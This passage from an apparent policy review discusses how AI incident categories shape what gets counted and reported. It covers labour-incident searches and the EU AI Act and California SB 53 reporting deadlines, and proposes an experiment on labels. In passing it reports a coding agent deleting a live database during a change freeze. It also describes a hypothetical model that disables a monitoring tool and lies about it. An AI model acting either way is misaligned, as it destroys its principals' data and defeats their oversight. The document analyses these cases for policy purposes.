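| Total | 487 | 184 |

Failures without an attacker make up 19% of all records but 47% of those with actual harm. A security team that counted every record would probably concentrate on attackers. If it counted only actual harm, it would have good reason to spend about as much on agents that go wrong by themselves as on attackers. One such agent, a coding agent, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Counting every record is still reasonable, because a demonstrated weakness may cause harm later. Kumar and colleagues warn that the records reflect what people chose to disclose and can't be used to measure how often agents fail.

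A missing category can keep a problem from being considered at all. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two public collections for incidents affecting workers in the United States. The OECD's monitor had a "workers" label, which returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. But the label covered people who build AI systems as well as people whose jobs the systems change.

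The AI Incident Database had no label for labour incidents, so Ledford searched the news reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", then read the matching incidents and judged 57 of them to be about labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, compared with only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation". A policymaker who tried one or two searches could easily conclude that AI had caused few problems at work.

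Ledford shows that the information is hard to find, but doesn't show that any government neglected workers because of it. The OECD's larger number may mislead in a different way, because heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes probably left entertainment overrepresented.

### Categories that set legal duties

Some laws attach a duty directly to a category. Sidhu and colleagues compare the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models:

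| Law | Category of incident | Time allowed for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European categories describe harm, so they don't cover near misses. If an AI system contributes to a patient's death, the reporting deadline is the same whether the doctor relied on it too much or the hospital had no fallback. But analysts could disagree about the harm itself. If a fault shuts down part of a power grid for a day, a company might argue that the disruption was reversible and so falls outside the infrastructure category.

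Reporting under SB 53 depends more on the cause of a failure. One type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The deception doesn't have to cause any harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool and then gives a false account of what it did. One engineer might call this deception, and another a confused attempt to finish a task. If the other conditions are met, whether the company has to tell the state depends on which classification they choose.

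The California law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. The European deadlines probably bind few companies so far. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

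Under these laws, the category changes a company's duty to report an incident, but a company that reports on time may still choose the wrong fix or none.

### Testing the effect of a label

None of the studies above changed an incident's label to see whether people chose different remedies. The closest evidence concerns effects on conclusions rather than repairs. For example, Kumar and colleagues cite audits of the US National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws, in which inconsistent entries could change the results of later research. Some organisations have probably fixed the wrong thing because of a wrong label, but the evidence here doesn't establish how often.

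Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the chosen category changes what gets fixed. They could give safety teams the same incident file and the same imaginary budget, then randomly tell some teams that analysts had classified the incident as overreliance and others that analysts had classified it as unpreparedness. A third group would get no label. If the overreliance group spent much more on the interface and the unpreparedness group spent much more on training, the label would have caused the difference, because everything else in the file was the same.

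The teams should include both engineers and people who run training. If engineers chose a new interface and trainers chose a course regardless of the label, Shappell and Wiegmann's mitigation bias would be the better explanation. Researchers could also vary the length of the file, because a label may affect a manager who sees only a chart of totals much more than one who has read the whole investigation.
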